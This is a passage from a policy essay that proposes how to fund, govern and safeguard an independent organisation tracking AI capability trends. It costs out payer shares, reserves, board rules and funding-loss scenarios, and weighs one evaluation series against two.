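Users' fees, the least certain part of the plan, would provide 20%, or $1.7m. If serving subscribers took 40% of their fees, as in the earlier example, the keeper would need about 57 firms paying $50,000 each. With only 12, it would fall about $1.3m short each year. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, which would put insurers' money at risk and might give some of them a reason to subscribe. AI companies shouldn't be subscribers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more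 than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside AI companies have no other significant business with them.

The last 15%, or $1.3m, would come from philanthropy. Donors can pay quickly for work that can't wait for a government budget, such as testing a model that a company is about to withdraw. Their share is the smallest partly because of an objection in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which maps the staff and funding links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long worried about AI. He asks how people would feel if charities funded by oil wealth paid the inspectors of oil companies. His map doesn't show that anyone changed a result, but his main concern is whether the public can trust the evaluators. Limiting each donor to 5% of the budget would reduce that concern without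 excluding everyone who understands the field.

The plan also needs a reserve of 18 months' costs, or $12.75m. Building it by saving a tenth of the budget each year would take 15 years, so one or more donors would have to provide it at the start, as a one-off gift outside the 5% limit. The gift would equal about 18% of the commitments METR announced in August 2026. At a 4% return, the untouched reserve would earn $510,000 a year, more than the archive and audit cost.

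### The board and early access to results

A seven-member board would govern the keeper. Scientific academies would appoint three members, the public funders two and the subscribers two, each for a single six-year term. AI companies and donors would appoint none. The board would hire the director and approve the budget, and staff would choose the tasks and score the models. Members could lose their seats early only for misconduct.

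Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows the limits of such rules. As Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Meta set up an irrevocable trust that initially received $130m over six years, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so its future budget is less protected than its members are.

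For a model already on sale, the company would see the model's result two working days before publication. It could point out factual errors but couldn't delay publication. For an unreleased model, the company would have ten working days to request redactions, limited to a short list of categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic's framework is a starting point for that list. It would stop evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would generally leave them free to publish the rest.

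Ministers, donors, subscribers and board members would get the results at the same time as everyone else, after American stock markets close. Anyone with an earlier copy, including the outside auditor, would have to agree not to trade on it.

### How published designs compare

Most published designs are for assessing individual AI systems, which requires somewhat different rules from measuring a trend. The design closest to this plan is from Kalkar and colleagues, who want a separate administrator to collect compulsory fees and to choose and pay licensed evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. The money would go into five accounts, covering evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much each account would get.

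Their reserve is useful because neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto spending it on repeat tests. A capability series could set aside $1m of its reserve on the same terms for linking old and new versions. Their system of bids and rotation is less suitable because each change of keeper would add another link to the trend.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This fee could start sooner than a compulsory levy, but a company expecting bad results could stay out. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose has the same weakness.

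*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that only money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. This budget could follow the same split, with the levy paying for model runs, the archive, the audit and $0.8m of testing software, and other payers supporting the staff who choose the tasks. The tasks would then be easier to defend against accusations of industry influence. The separation would be incomplete, though, because the keeper would still have to find savings somewhere if it lost the levy.

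*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also discusses combining payers, including insurers, business users and regulators, but says there is little evidence on how well alternatives to company payment work. Experience in other fields supports parts of this plan, but no one has tried the whole plan.

### If the public grant ends

Losing the public grant would leave a gap of $3.4m a year. The reserve could fill it for 3.75 years, long enough for at least one new budget round and perhaps an election.

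That calculation assumes the other three payers keep paying. If the same legislature also repealed the levy, the gap would grow to about $5.5m a year, and the reserve would last about two years and four months. The keeper could reduce this risk by getting its grant and levy from different countries. A European grant and an American levy, for instance, would be less likely to be cut in the same budget dispute.

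### If tasks become four times as long

If task length doubled twice, from 160 to 640 hours, the annual budget for tasks and baselines would rise from $2.2m to $8.8m. At one doubling every four months, this would take eight months. The reserve could cover the extra $6.6m a year for just under two years, or for about 15 months if the public grant had also ended.

But the costs would keep rising. After a full year, a new set of tasks would cost $17.6m, and the extra $15.4m would exceed the whole reserve. Adding a fifth or sixth payer would only delay the problem.

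The keeper would do better to hold this part of the budget at $2.2m and time people on fewer tasks. It could still afford three baselines on each of seven 640-hour tasks, and experts could estimate the times for the other 23 for about $7,000. If the experts' estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two, the keeper could use the seven timed tasks to measure the estimates' average bias to within a factor of 1.3, or about a month and a half of progress.

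After two more doublings, the same money would cover only one task, and each attempt would take 64 weeks. The funding agreement should therefore let the keeper switch to another measure of difficulty before then, with enough overlap to link the two measures.

### If a company withdraws access

Losing free tokens would change little, because the keeper would already pay list price for public models. If the company closed the keeper's accounts, the keeper might still be able to buy access through a cloud provider. If not, it could measure other companies' models and estimate the capabilities of the missing ones from public benchmark scores, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

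Suppose the company had supplied three of the 12 models measured each year. Losing them would increase the standard error of the one-year trend by about 15%. If the company had the best models, the series would also underestimate the frontier. The doubling time would still be about right if the company's lead over its rivals stayed constant, but a growing lead would make progress look slower than it was.

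The keeper couldn't replace unreleased models in this way. METR's study at Anthropic suggests how much this might matter. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate, but it could be larger at a company that waits longer to release its models.

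### Compared with a single payer

| | Combined plan | Single public agency | Single foundation | Commercial keeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Often loses one payer, rarely all | Good while the legislature supports it | Depends on one donor's priorities | Depends on sales |
| Independence | No payer has a majority | Weak against ministers | Weak against the donor | Weak against large customers |
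| Speed | Slow to set up | Slow to hire | Fastest to start | Fast if customers want the work |
| Access | Buys public models, negotiates for others | Strongest if backed by law | Same as the combined plan | Good while companies are customers |
| Cost | $8.5m a year and a $12.75m reserve | Similar, with less fundraising | Similar, with the least administration | Little public money, but large sales needed |

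If each of the four payers had a 10% chance of stopping in any year, independently of the others, the combined plan would lose at least one payer in 34% of years and all four in 0.01%. A series with a single payer would lose all its funding in 10% of years. The combined plan's director would therefore spend more time replacing lost income but would rarely have to close the series.

The case for a public agency is stronger than its slow hiring suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are so few frontier labs, a government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The agency would need enough staff to keep up with every model release. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre, which could compete with industry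 for staff more easily than an ordinary government office.

American agencies currently play a more limited role. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. NIST has started an AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models that developers submit voluntarily. It keeps the test data hidden, which is good practice for a long-running series of measurements, but its first three tasks cover only image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will make it harder for agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. An agency remains the best choice for secret or dangerous tests, but public measurement of trends should be more independent of whichever administration is in power.

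A foundation could start the series within months, as donors did for METR and Epoch AI, while governments and companies argued over how much each should pay. If a business ran the series, it might have to please the companies it measured. Kalkar and colleagues compare this problem with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another.

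### One series or two

The same $8.5m could fund two keepers with ten staff each, but a single keeper would waste less, since two would each need their own managers, secure computers and testing software. Two keepers would also compete for the few people who know how to do this work, and each could afford only half as many long baselines. Officials might later use the duplication as a reason to cut one of them, as happened with the carbon dioxide records.

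Two keepers could find errors that one would miss. Suppose a full-sized series has a random error of 0.3 doublings and a typical bias of 0.5 doublings from its choice of tasks and judges. Its total error is

√(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.58

With half the tasks, each smaller series would have a random error of about 0.42 doublings, but averaging the two would bring it back to 0.3. If their biases were unrelated, the average bias would fall to about 0.35, and the total error to 0.46. If each series had to spend $2m of its budget on fixed costs, the total error would be about 0.50, still lower than for one large series. But if both also had the same bias, the total error would be about 0.62, slightly higher than for one large series.

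The second series is valuable only if it measures progress differently from the first. Two suites of automatically marked software tasks might agree closely and both exaggerate progress in ordinary work. The company data that Naam analysed were useful because they came from real research and did not match extrapolations from benchmarks. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to give several evaluators access and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

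Outsiders can do some checking without a second series. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both re-analysed METR's results, which shows how much the organisation running a series gains from publishing its data. But they couldn't tell from those data how models would do on a different set of tasks.

A full-sized series with a small, separate check seems the best compromise. The second keeper could have two staff, ten 160-hour tasks with three baselines each, and funding to test six models a year with three runs per task. At the prices used above, this would cost about $1.65m, or 19% of the budget, leaving $6.85m for the main series. If the main series had 30 such tasks and a random error of 0.3 doublings, a single comparison would reliably detect only disagreements of at least about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress. Repeated comparisons could detect smaller ones. The second keeper should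 choose tasks unlike those in the main series, including some that call for judgement, and have its own right to publish.
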